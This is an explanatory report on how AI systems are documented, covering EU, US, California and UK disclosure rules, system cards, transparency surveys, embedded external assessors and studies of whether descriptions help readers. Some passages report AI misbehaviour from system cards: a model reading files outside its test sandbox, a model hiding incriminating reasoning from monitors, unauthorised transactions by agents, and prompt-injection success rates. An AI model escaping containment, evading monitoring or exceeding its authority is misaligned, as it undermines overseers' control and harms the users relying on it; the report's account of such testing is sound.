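| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Tasks, architecture, how to connect the model to other software, limits on inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data |
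| Training-data summary | The public | The kinds of data and their main sources |

Annex XI begins with basic facts, including the acceptable use policy, release date, number of parameters and licence (unofficial copy in DATUREX's *Annex XI*). The amount of detail should suit the model's "size and risk profile" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*). The list for companies that build on a model, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, starts in much the same way.

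Both lists require more detail about how a model works than about how well it performs. Providers have to include evaluation results in the Annex XI documentation only if their model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Annex XII does not list test results. The Act does require the information to give companies a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider that disclosed nothing about known failures would arguably be in breach. But a recruitment company that wants to know how often a model misreads a CV has no clear right to that figure, and should run its own test.

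Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the two technical descriptions unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish the training-data summary.

#### The Code of Practice form

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII. For each item, the form specifies whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. For example, the authorities can learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the companies receive only a range. One form can therefore give different readers different levels of detail. The Global Explanation Checklist leaves the assessor to work out how much detail each reader should get.

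Signing the code is voluntary, and a completed form does not prove that the provider has obeyed the law. The Digital Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the form is a convenient way to show compliance.

#### The training-data summary

The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. It has three parts: general information about the provider, the model and the size of the data; a list of sources; and how the provider handles matters such as copyright and illegal content. The list of sources covers public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and AI-generated data. For web pages, a large provider has to name the top 10% of the internet domains it collected, by amount of content. For data licensed from rights holders, it only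 has to state that it has such data and the kind of content.

The template is shorter and less technical than a datasheet because it is meant for the public and for people, such as authors, who want to enforce their rights. A deployer can learn little from it about whether the data suits a particular use.

### Rules in the United States

American rules on predictive tools in healthcare came closer to giving a system's everyday users a global explanation. Since January 2025, certified medical records software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, known risks and limits, training data, validation and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the software had to offer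 users this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link, with a separate entry for uses outside the tool's scope.

These attributes cover performance, risks, limitations and training data, four of the six subjects in the table above. Clinicians could also access them from the software itself, where the clinicians interviewed about such information wanted it.

The government is now abolishing the requirement. In the fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the responsible federal office, proposed to "fully remove" its AI model card requirements, along with 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying medical records software. The final version of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria but still removed the model card requirements, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most changes take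 effect in late December, 60 days after the rule's scheduled publication on October 28, and a few take effect on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones.

California has moved in the opposite direction, with two laws that took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary has 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. It does not cover how the system works or how well it performs.

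SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new one. The report must cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, and its supported languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law focuses mainly on catastrophic risk rather than ordinary errors, such as a wrongly refused loan.

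### Public-sector records in the United Kingdom

The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. A department publishes a short plain-language account of the tool and its purpose, then gives more detail on who is responsible for it, how it fits into a decision, what staff can review, the model and data, and the risks and safeguards.

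This record covers how a system works and its risks, and anyone can read it, including the people a department makes decisions about. But the duty comes from government policy rather than statute, and it doesn't apply to private companies such as the bank. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions does cover private organisations, but it is advisory, and the ICO put it under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025.

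### Trade secrets, security and cost

The argument for compulsory descriptions is that a provider knows how it trained and tested its system, while a deployer often can't find out and an affected person almost never can. A provider with a weak system also has a reason to keep quiet about it. A legal duty makes it harder for that provider to gain an advantage over a competitor that reports its failures honestly.

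Developers object that descriptions can give away trade secrets. In a December 2025 lawsuit against AB 2013, the AI company xAI claimed that the law would force it to reveal valuable information about its datasets. The objection has some force for training data, because a competitor could save time and money by copying a good selection of sources. It is much weaker for other items on the checklist. For example, nobody could rebuild the bank's loan system from knowing that it wrongly flags 30% of good borrowers under 25.

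Security is a better reason to withhold some details. If a provider published the exact rules of its filters, an attacker could look for requests that pass them. But a deployer who doesn't know that a model sometimes follows hidden instructions can't protect against this. One solution is to give the deployer the failure rate and the test conditions, and to give the prompts that succeeded only to the authority. The Code of Practice form separates readers in this way. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

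The third objection is that developers should not have to pay for information that nobody has shown helps patients. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified its proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Supporters can reply that the requirement had been in force for less than two years, and that the lack of evidence for a benefit is no reason to think there is none. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, and a fair comparison would need the cost of the model cards alone.

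The EU has tried to reduce the cost of this duty without removing it. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. If the form only shortens the answers, it may not save much, because companies will still have to do the tests and keep the records, which are probably the expensive part.

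Other critics think some of these laws require too little, especially about training data. Under the EU template, a developer that has collected data from two million internet domains has to name only the 200,000 with the most content. A large newspaper will probably be on the list, but a photographer with a small website probably won't, even if the developer used every picture on it to train the model. AB 2013 has a similar weakness. A developer can disclose that its data includes copyrighted works without naming any of them, so an author can't learn from the disclosure whether her own work was used.

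Defenders of a short summary argue that a complete list would be unreadable and would reveal the developer's choices to competitors. A search page could meet both objections. The photographer would enter her domain and learn whether the developer had used it, and a limit on searches would make it hard for a competitor to reconstruct the whole list.

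## How complete and accurate are published descriptions?

Suppose the manager of the online shop described earlier is choosing a language model for the agent that handles complaints, and wants to know whether the published descriptions tell her enough. The agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and most of the text it reads comes from strangers. The manager can accept a few mistaken refunds a week, but not an agent that a fraudster can manipulate. She has one day, so she reads each document's summary and opening sections, and consults the rest only to answer specific questions.

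### System cards from two developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22. Its summary begins with the same four subjects, in the same order, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. The contents list of the earlier card is therefore probably a fair guide to how Anthropic divides up the space:

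| Part of the Fable and Mythos card | Pages | Closest item on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, with training data and usage policy | 3 | Training data, limitations |
| Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | 31 | Risks |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Risks |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | Risks |
| Misuse of agents, and attacks on them | 13 | Risks |
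| Alignment: whether the model behaves as its developers intend | 49 | Risks |
| Model welfare: the model's apparent preferences and distress | 27 | None |
| Capabilities | 40 | Performance |

Risks take up 125 of these 195 pages, or 64%. Training data and the training process take up about one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) opens with seven main findings on safety. OpenAI's cards tend to be shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's "giant doorstops". A manager with only one day would get little use from the extra pages, but Anthropic also publishes short summary tables for its models on its Transparency Hub website and describes them as "accessible highlights" (Anthropic, 2026).

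Here is what the manager would find under each item of the checklist:

| Item | Anthropic's two cards | OpenAI's card | Enough for the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Fable and Mythos are the same trained model with different safeguards; Opus 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 | A model, plus a separate system that monitors every run in which the model uses tools | Yes, since she builds the rest herself |
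| Process | An outline of training; on Anthropic's own website, written safety instructions improve how the model handles harmful requests | The model reasons before it answers, and a policy tells it when to ask the user for approval | Partly |
| Performance | Results on coding, research and office tasks, mostly compared with earlier models | Results on health questions and factual errors, compared with earlier models | No, she needs her own test |
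| Risks | Many tests, including weaknesses | Many tests, including weaknesses | Yes, if she reads the figures carefully |
| Limitations | A link to a policy on prohibited uses; "Output quality varies by language" | Detailed warnings about what the tests can't show | No |
| Training data | Types of source, two cleaning methods, and how the web crawler behaves | "Diverse datasets", filtered partly to remove personal information | Barely |

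The process row can mislead a shop that builds its own agent. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website improved the model's behaviour, but the shop writes its own instructions and can't assume they will bring the same benefit.

OpenAI's approval policy is closer to what the shop needs. OpenAI tested several models in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions designed to provoke mistakes. The policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 38.0% to 7.4%. The shop's rate should be lower than in these tests, but 4.3% is high enough that the manager should have the payment software enforce the refund limit.

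#### One risk, two very different figures

The manager mainly worries about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic's summary reports that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better than" its predecessor, Opus 5, on every such test in the card. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), shortens this to "more resistant than Opus 5". Neither phrase gives a rate, so she would have to look for one in the chapter on agents.

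OpenAI gives two rates near the front of its card. In the company's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden instructions, so about two in 1,000 succeeded. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks, allowing 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the gap between the two figures. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is

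1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably harder to resist as well. A fraudster can send unlimited complaints, so the manager should plan for the higher figure. A summary that gave only the 99.79% would have been accurate but misleading.

Both companies also report unfavorable results. Anthropic says that when it tested models as agents, without the extra safeguards it adds in normal use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is less likely to reveal incriminating reasoning. These disclosures are some evidence that the cards are not just advertising, although readers can't see what a company left out.

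#### Limits of the tests and limits of use

OpenAI is careful to state the limitations of its evidence. In one test, it planted tempting shortcuts in very difficult hacking exercises. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI warns that this does not show the model would respect every boundary in real use. The shop also needs to know the model's limitations in use, such as a language or a type of complaint for which it should not rely on the model.

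Anthropic states a limit of this kind when it says that quality varies by language, but nobody can check it before relying on an answer. A shop with Polish customers would have to look at the multilingual test results near the end of the card, which may not cover Polish. The contents list has no chapter on intended or unsuitable uses, though Mitchell and colleagues included both in the original model card.

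#### Training data

Anthropic would probably earn the checklist's tick for information about the data, because so little is required for it. The manager still couldn't tell how much data there was or how much of it came from other AI models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on Opus 5, reports that the number of parameters, the architecture and the training methods are also missing, though the shop can manage without these.

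The public summaries that EU law requires add a little detail. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, the largest of the three ranges on the form. Anthropic (2026) reports collecting data for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge. The July date may reflect how long the web crawler ran, not which data this model learned from.

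### What surveys of documentation have found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) is a newer, smaller survey that also covers the leading developers. The team first read 100 cards on Hugging Face and classed each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards had something on architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety tests, about 60% on bias and on unsuitable uses, and about 20% on interpretability. The entries on safety and bias were often superficial.

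The surveys all found technical facts easier to find than limits, and Rao and colleagues' much larger collection of cards supports this. Their results differ on evaluation, which was one of the emptiest sections in 2024 but appeared in over 90% of the newer sample. Practice may have improved, or the 100 cards, chosen to span different types of model, may be better than average. A card that names a metric could also count as mentioning evaluation without having a proper section on it.

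Mamirov and colleagues then used software to score the documentation of 50 models out of 100. Tests of safety and serious risks account for 45 points, and training data for 15. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80%, while smaller providers got between 40% and 65%. The biggest losses were on three topics, each worth four points per model, so that the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on any one of them:

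| Topic | Points lost | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour by the model | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety | 116 | 58% |

The ranking partly reflects the weights. How often a model refuses requests is worth only one point, so this topic could lose at most 50 points, even if no developer mentioned it. The paper refers to 23 scored topics, but its table lists 36, which makes the scores hard to reproduce.

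The table has more serious gaps for readers like the shop's manager. It has no entry for how well a model does its tasks, so a developer could get full marks without publishing any results on them. It also has no entry for known limitations other than unsuitable uses.

#### Why the same company can score 80 and 14

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in the same month as the Atlas, reported much worse results. It rated 13 developers on a 100-point scale, and the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, at 95. xAI, which was among the best in the Atlas, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

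The two lists cover different subjects. The index covers how a developer obtained its data, how much computing power it used and what happens after release, the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The Atlas gives most of its points to safety tests. A developer that publishes many safety results but little about its data can therefore score well on the Atlas and badly on the index, so readers need to see the questions behind a "transparency" score to interpret it.

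Together, the surveys and the September cards suggest that developers who share models on Hugging Face describe how a model is built but neglect its risks, while the leading companies publish long accounts of risks and little about data and architecture.

AI agents are worse documented than the models inside them. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no disclosed results from outside testers. If the shop's manager bought a finished agent instead of building one, she would probably get less information.

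### Why descriptions have gaps

Mamirov and colleagues name four causes of poor documentation. Good documentation takes staff and time. Companies want to keep methods and data from competitors. The people who know the facts work in separate teams, and developers face several overlapping formats with no authority to choose between them. Few people can check a description, so a poor one has few consequences for its developer.

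Limited resources probably explain the gaps on Hugging Face better than those at the largest companies. A student who shares a model in her spare time can't run dozens of safety tests. But a company that writes 49 pages on alignment could also write a second page on training data, so secrecy is the more likely reason there.

Fear of liability may also lead companies to leave out known flaws. If a bank wrote that its loan system wrongly flags young borrowers, a rejected applicant could use the sentence in court as proof that the bank knew. But withholding a known limit is also legally risky, because a company that warned its customers is in a better position than one that knew and didn't.

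Small developers do have some incentive to write more documentation. When Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that previously had little or no documentation, weekly downloads tended to rise, though the correlation was only moderate.

The cards also lack a common format. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section headings in the 100 cards on Hugging Face. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and licence information appeared under eight. Software that looks for a heading called "Limitations" would miss a card that puts the same facts under "Known issues". The researchers propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of an important model would publish in a form computers can read. They prefer this to a new type of card, which developers might ignore, and to a worldwide legal standard, which could take years to agree.

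### Can software write and score the cards?

If developers lack time, language models could write the first draft. Liu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searches a model's paper and code for relevant passages and writes a model card from them. They reported that its cards were more complete and objective than those written by people.

Mamirov and colleagues used language models to judge existing documentation instead. Their software works in four steps:

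1. It writes search queries for each topic, such as resistance to attacks.
2. A search service collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models separately label the information as detailed, mentioned or absent.
4. The majority label counts, and the software adds up the weighted points.

Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, a regulator could repeat the exercise every week.

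The search is the weak point, because a label of "absent" can mean either that the developer published nothing or that the search missed a page in a long PDF. Using three judges doesn't fix this, since they all read the same passages and will all be wrong if the relevant page is missing. A majority vote helps when the judges' mistakes are independent. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Mamirov and colleagues tested their software on many kinds of models, which shows that it can handle different formats. To find out how often its labels are right, people would have to read the same documents and compare their answers with the software's.

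Software that writes cards can make a worse mistake than software that scores them. If scoring software wrongly marks an item absent, the developer has a reason to object. But if a language model fills an empty field with a plausible number of training examples, the card looks more complete and nobody has a reason to complain. A safer tool would attach the source passage to each statement and leave the field blank if it found none. It could still only repeat what the developer had written, including any errors.

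### A complete description can be false

Software and surveys mostly measure whether information is included, not whether it is true. The developers' own corrections show that included information can be false.

The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 misdescribed the model's training data. It stated that Anthropic had trained the model on only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark for abstract reasoning, but Anthropic had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a selection from both. It also charted scores on the public test, which a reader would naturally have taken as results on unfamiliar puzzles. Anthropic corrected the statement on the day it released the model. It also replaced the chart with results on a separate set of puzzles that it had not used in training. An assessor who checked only whether each item was reported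 would have given both versions the same marks.

Other errors come from how a company runs a test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic lowered some benchmark scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after it found unintended solutions.

A comparison can also mislead when every number in it is correct. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) examines the table on the launch page for Opus 5.5. On a test of scientific work, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Anthropic states on the page that it tested Opus 5.5 with the effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, at maximum, but doesn't state the setting used for Opus 5. If Opus 5 ran at a lower setting, some of the improvement comes from the setting. Maier objects that customers can't tell from the page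 whether this happened, but he doesn't accuse Anthropic of it.

Some cards name tests without giving the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the card for Opus 4.5, thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro did this for many tests. He found several instances in Anthropic's 150 pages too. Naming a test without its result is still slightly better than not mentioning it, because readers at least know what to ask for.

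Assessors can score a description's accuracy separately from its completeness if they have something to compare it with. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores the summary as a whole at 100 for completeness but only 60 for correctness. AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that assessors could not find a public summary for that earlier model, although the legal duty to publish one had already begun when Anthropic released the model.

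### How an outsider can check a claim

The easiest check is to compare a company's documents with one another, as with the two phrases about prompt injection. This catches contradictions but not a mistake that the company repeats in all of them.

Repeating a test is a stronger check, but it is usually harder than it sounds because developers rarely publish all the settings, as the study behind Evaluation Cards found. It is also possible only when the test's questions are available. The shop can't repeat a test that OpenAI built from its users' private conversations, but it can run its own test using the 300 past complaints it has collected.

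Checking most other claims requires evidence that the company does not publish, such as the model's full reasoning or the records of its test runs. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Fable and Mythos card itself, and outside evaluators tested some versions before release. Outside evaluators can find facts that the company missed. During one external test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and described it in the card.

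#### What METR could and could not verify

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models from both companies before release, under different conditions:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Unpaid | Standard non-disclosure agreement |
| Access | The model, for 10 business days | The final model and a "railfree" version, with the model's unedited reasoning, and the company's answers to a questionnaire |
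| Control over the text | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text |

METR (2026) used five tasks to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, or had done so during the development of Opus 5.5. METR states that the work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment.

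Anthropic concludes in its summary that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and adds that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". METR, the external tester, had looked for evidence on a related question, with a small set of tasks and two weeks of access. The quoted statement can be true, but a hurried reader might think that METR had confirmed Anthropic's conclusion.

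The publishing terms matter as much as the evaluator's access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) saw more than an ordinary customer can, but OpenAI could in principle have blocked a report it didn't like. METR opens both reports with a note on these conditions, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the reports, though they still can't tell what any earlier draft contained.

#### Assessors inside the companies

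Both companies have since gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

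OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This should make it much harder for a false statement in a system card to go unnoticed. An assessor with an employee's access could have compared the statement about the ARC puzzles with the training records. A test through the public interface would probably not have revealed the error.

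These assessors are less independent than bank examiners because they work under agreements with the companies, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. An agreed scope can also leave out an awkward subject, so no one has to censor the report. Redactions and delays have legitimate uses, for example when a report describes an attack that still works. Assessors could publish the number of redactions, the reason for each and the length of any delay to show that a company uses them only for legitimate purposes.

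Embedded assessors also concentrate on severe risks. They are unlikely to check whether a model handles complaints worse in Polish than in English, so deployers still need to test for ordinary errors.

### Keeping a description up to date

A description can be accurate at release and wrong a month later. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log within four weeks, including the corrected health scores, a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, and new appendices on related products. Anthropic keeps similar logs.

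A useful entry gives both the old and new values. When Anthropic corrected a score for Opus 4.6, it recorded the change from 70.7% to 70.6%, so a reader who had copied the old figure could see that the mistake hardly mattered. In its entry on the health scores, OpenAI stated only that it had revised the values and why. Someone who had chosen Astra partly for those scores would need a saved copy of the first version to find out how far off the original scores were.

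These logs record changes to the document, but the model can change too. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the figures published at launch. If the manager tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the column with that name in a September card may describe a slightly different version. She should record the exact version she tests.

#### Recording hazards and fixes

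*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala et al., 2025) proposed a "hazard-aware system card", which would keep a running record of a system's known hazards and their fixes. Each hazard would get an identifier, as already happens in software security, where every publicly known flaw has a number and users can look up whether their version contains it.

For the model behind the shop's agent, an invented entry might read:

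| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model follows instructions hidden in a customer's message |
| Found | In March, by an outside tester |
| Test | The same 200 messages for every version |
| Version 1.3 | Followed the instructions in 9 of 200 |
| Version 1.4 | Followed the instructions in 3 of 200 |
| Status | Reduced, not removed |
| What deployers should do | Enforce payment limits outside the model |

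Such an entry would save the manager from comparing two 200-page cards. She could also see from the counts that the improvement is uncertain, since a drop from nine to three in a test of this size could be due to chance.

The comparison with software flaws has limits. A programmer can often remove a flaw completely by changing a few lines, then show that the old attack fails. Retraining a language model usually only makes a behaviour rarer, and it can make another more common. Opus 5.5, for instance, handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A field that offers only "open" and "fixed" would therefore be misleading. Each new version also needs tests for old hazards as well as new ones.

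That requires developers to keep their old tests, which they have reasons to drop. OpenAI retired two sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. Even a test that easy can show that an old weakness has returned. OpenAI does retest its models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds. A hazard record would be a natural place to publish those results.

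## Do these descriptions help their readers?

A description of an AI system can be complete, accurate and up to date without helping its readers. It could help them understand the system better, rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong, or make a better decision about whether to adopt it. Each of these effects needs its own test.

One benefit does not guarantee another. A clerk could explain correctly how the bank's loan system works and still accept whatever it recommends. More trust isn't always an improvement either. Suppose the system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a clerk reaches the right decision whenever she overrules a wrong one:

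| | Before she reads the document | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations she overrules | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

She now follows the system more often, but her decisions are no better.

### A short card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short card helps people argue for or against adopting a system. They designed the card with 12 people in three focus groups. It covers the system's data, models, accuracy, benefits, risks and safeguards, and where to report problems. They compared it with a longer report on the same subjects.

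The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person used the card for one of two hypothetical systems and the report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads licence plates. Participants then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

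| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The gains of 1.0 to 1.4 points are about as large as the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. That is a big effect for a change of format, and people also finished sooner.

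The study is weaker evidence that the card improved participants' understanding. Emails earned the best marks if they made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has a section for each of these topics, so a participant could take a point from every section without understanding any of them. The researchers did not ask factual questions about the systems, and an email could earn full marks whichever recommendation it made.

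Some participants thought the card left out too much. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues do not want the card to replace detailed reports, especially where a company must prove it complies with the law.

### Choosing between two models

Rao and colleagues ran two experiments comparing the risk reports that their RiskRAG software drafts with the risk sections of model cards. They chose cards whose risk sections were fuller than usual, which made the comparison fairer.

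In the first experiment, 50 developers rated both kinds of document from 1 to 5. RiskRAG scored 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the model cards. For giving clear ways to reduce those risks, it scored 4.08, compared with 3.08. It also scored higher for being easy to understand, 4.17 to 3.75, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The second experiment was closer to a real adoption decision. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a task such as transcribing speech for subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions, then read about a real incident and the risk information on both models, and could change their choice. Each participant did this once with RiskRAG and once with ordinary model cards, using a different pair of models each time.

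Three researchers counted the risks and safeguards in each participant's explanation and rated its reasoning. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG. Media professionals' explanations also improved, but not significantly.

It is unclear whether anyone chose a better model. After reading RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading the model cards. But Rao and colleagues had deliberately picked models of similar quality, so there was no right answer. A stricter test would include a plainly unsuitable model, such as one that fails on recordings with background noise when the task is to subtitle street interviews. Researchers could then count how many people still chose it.

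Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading the risk information. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more careful thought. However, the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the model cards. Participants read about an incident in both cases, which may have caused much of the drop.

In both studies, a format's popularity was a poor guide to how much it helped readers. Members of the public were the most enthusiastic about the Impact Assessment Card, but their emails improved least. Media professionals were the most enthusiastic about RiskRAG, but they were the only group that did not improve significantly.

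### Telling people where an AI fails

Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. An abstract on Stanford Health Care's website reports a 2020 study of 11 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Compared with working alone, their odds of a correct diagnosis were about 4.3 times as high when an AI assistant was right and about a quarter as high when it was wrong. By those figures, a pathologist who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 94% of the time with correct advice and about 50% with wrong advice.

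A global explanation could reduce this harm by telling people beforehand which cases the AI handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with 225 online workers. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images and identify birds. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notes appeared on ten of the 30 items, all of them types that the AI handled badly.

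People with the AI and the notes beat people who worked alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. There was no significant difference on the satellite images, where people already got about 90% right without help. But a comparison with people who had the AI without the notes, which isolates the effect of the notes, showed no significant gain in overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

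The notes clearly helped with one pair of woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers followed its mistakes and did worse than people with no AI. People who also saw the notes avoided this loss.

When judging whether reviews were fake, participants with the notes did no better than those without them on the reviews where the AI was only 20% accurate. Since a review is either real or fake, they could have got 80% of these right by always reversing the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI. A limitation may therefore need to come with an instruction, such as "assess this applicant without the system".

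#### When an accuracy figure helps

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of telling people how well an AI performs. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's predictions | 79.0% |
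| Predictions, and a statement before the task that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Predictions, each with the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Predictions, each with the AI's accuracy on similar people and overall | 81.5% |

Only the groups that received information about each case did significantly better than people without an AI, and their gain was small. Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar people added 1.4 correct answers out of 40. A person who followed the AI every time would have scored 80%.

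The single statement about overall accuracy is most like the performance information in a typical document. It hardly improved results, but it raised the odds of people following the AI by about 31%. The estimated increase was about as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, although the increase for wrong predictions was not statistically significant on its own.

The accuracy on similar people is also general information because it describes a whole group, but participants saw it when they needed it. The bank could do the same by showing the system's error rate for under-25s whenever a clerk opens a young person's application. But these figures have to be correct. Behzad and colleagues showed a misleadingly high figure with half of the AI's mistakes, and people who saw those figures followed the mistakes more often than people who saw only the predictions.

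Too many warnings could also do harm by leading people to ignore good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of experts at answering questions, found that they missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases, while it misled them in 1.7%. The study also cites a review in which too little reliance was more common than too much.

### What pathologists wanted, and what they remembered

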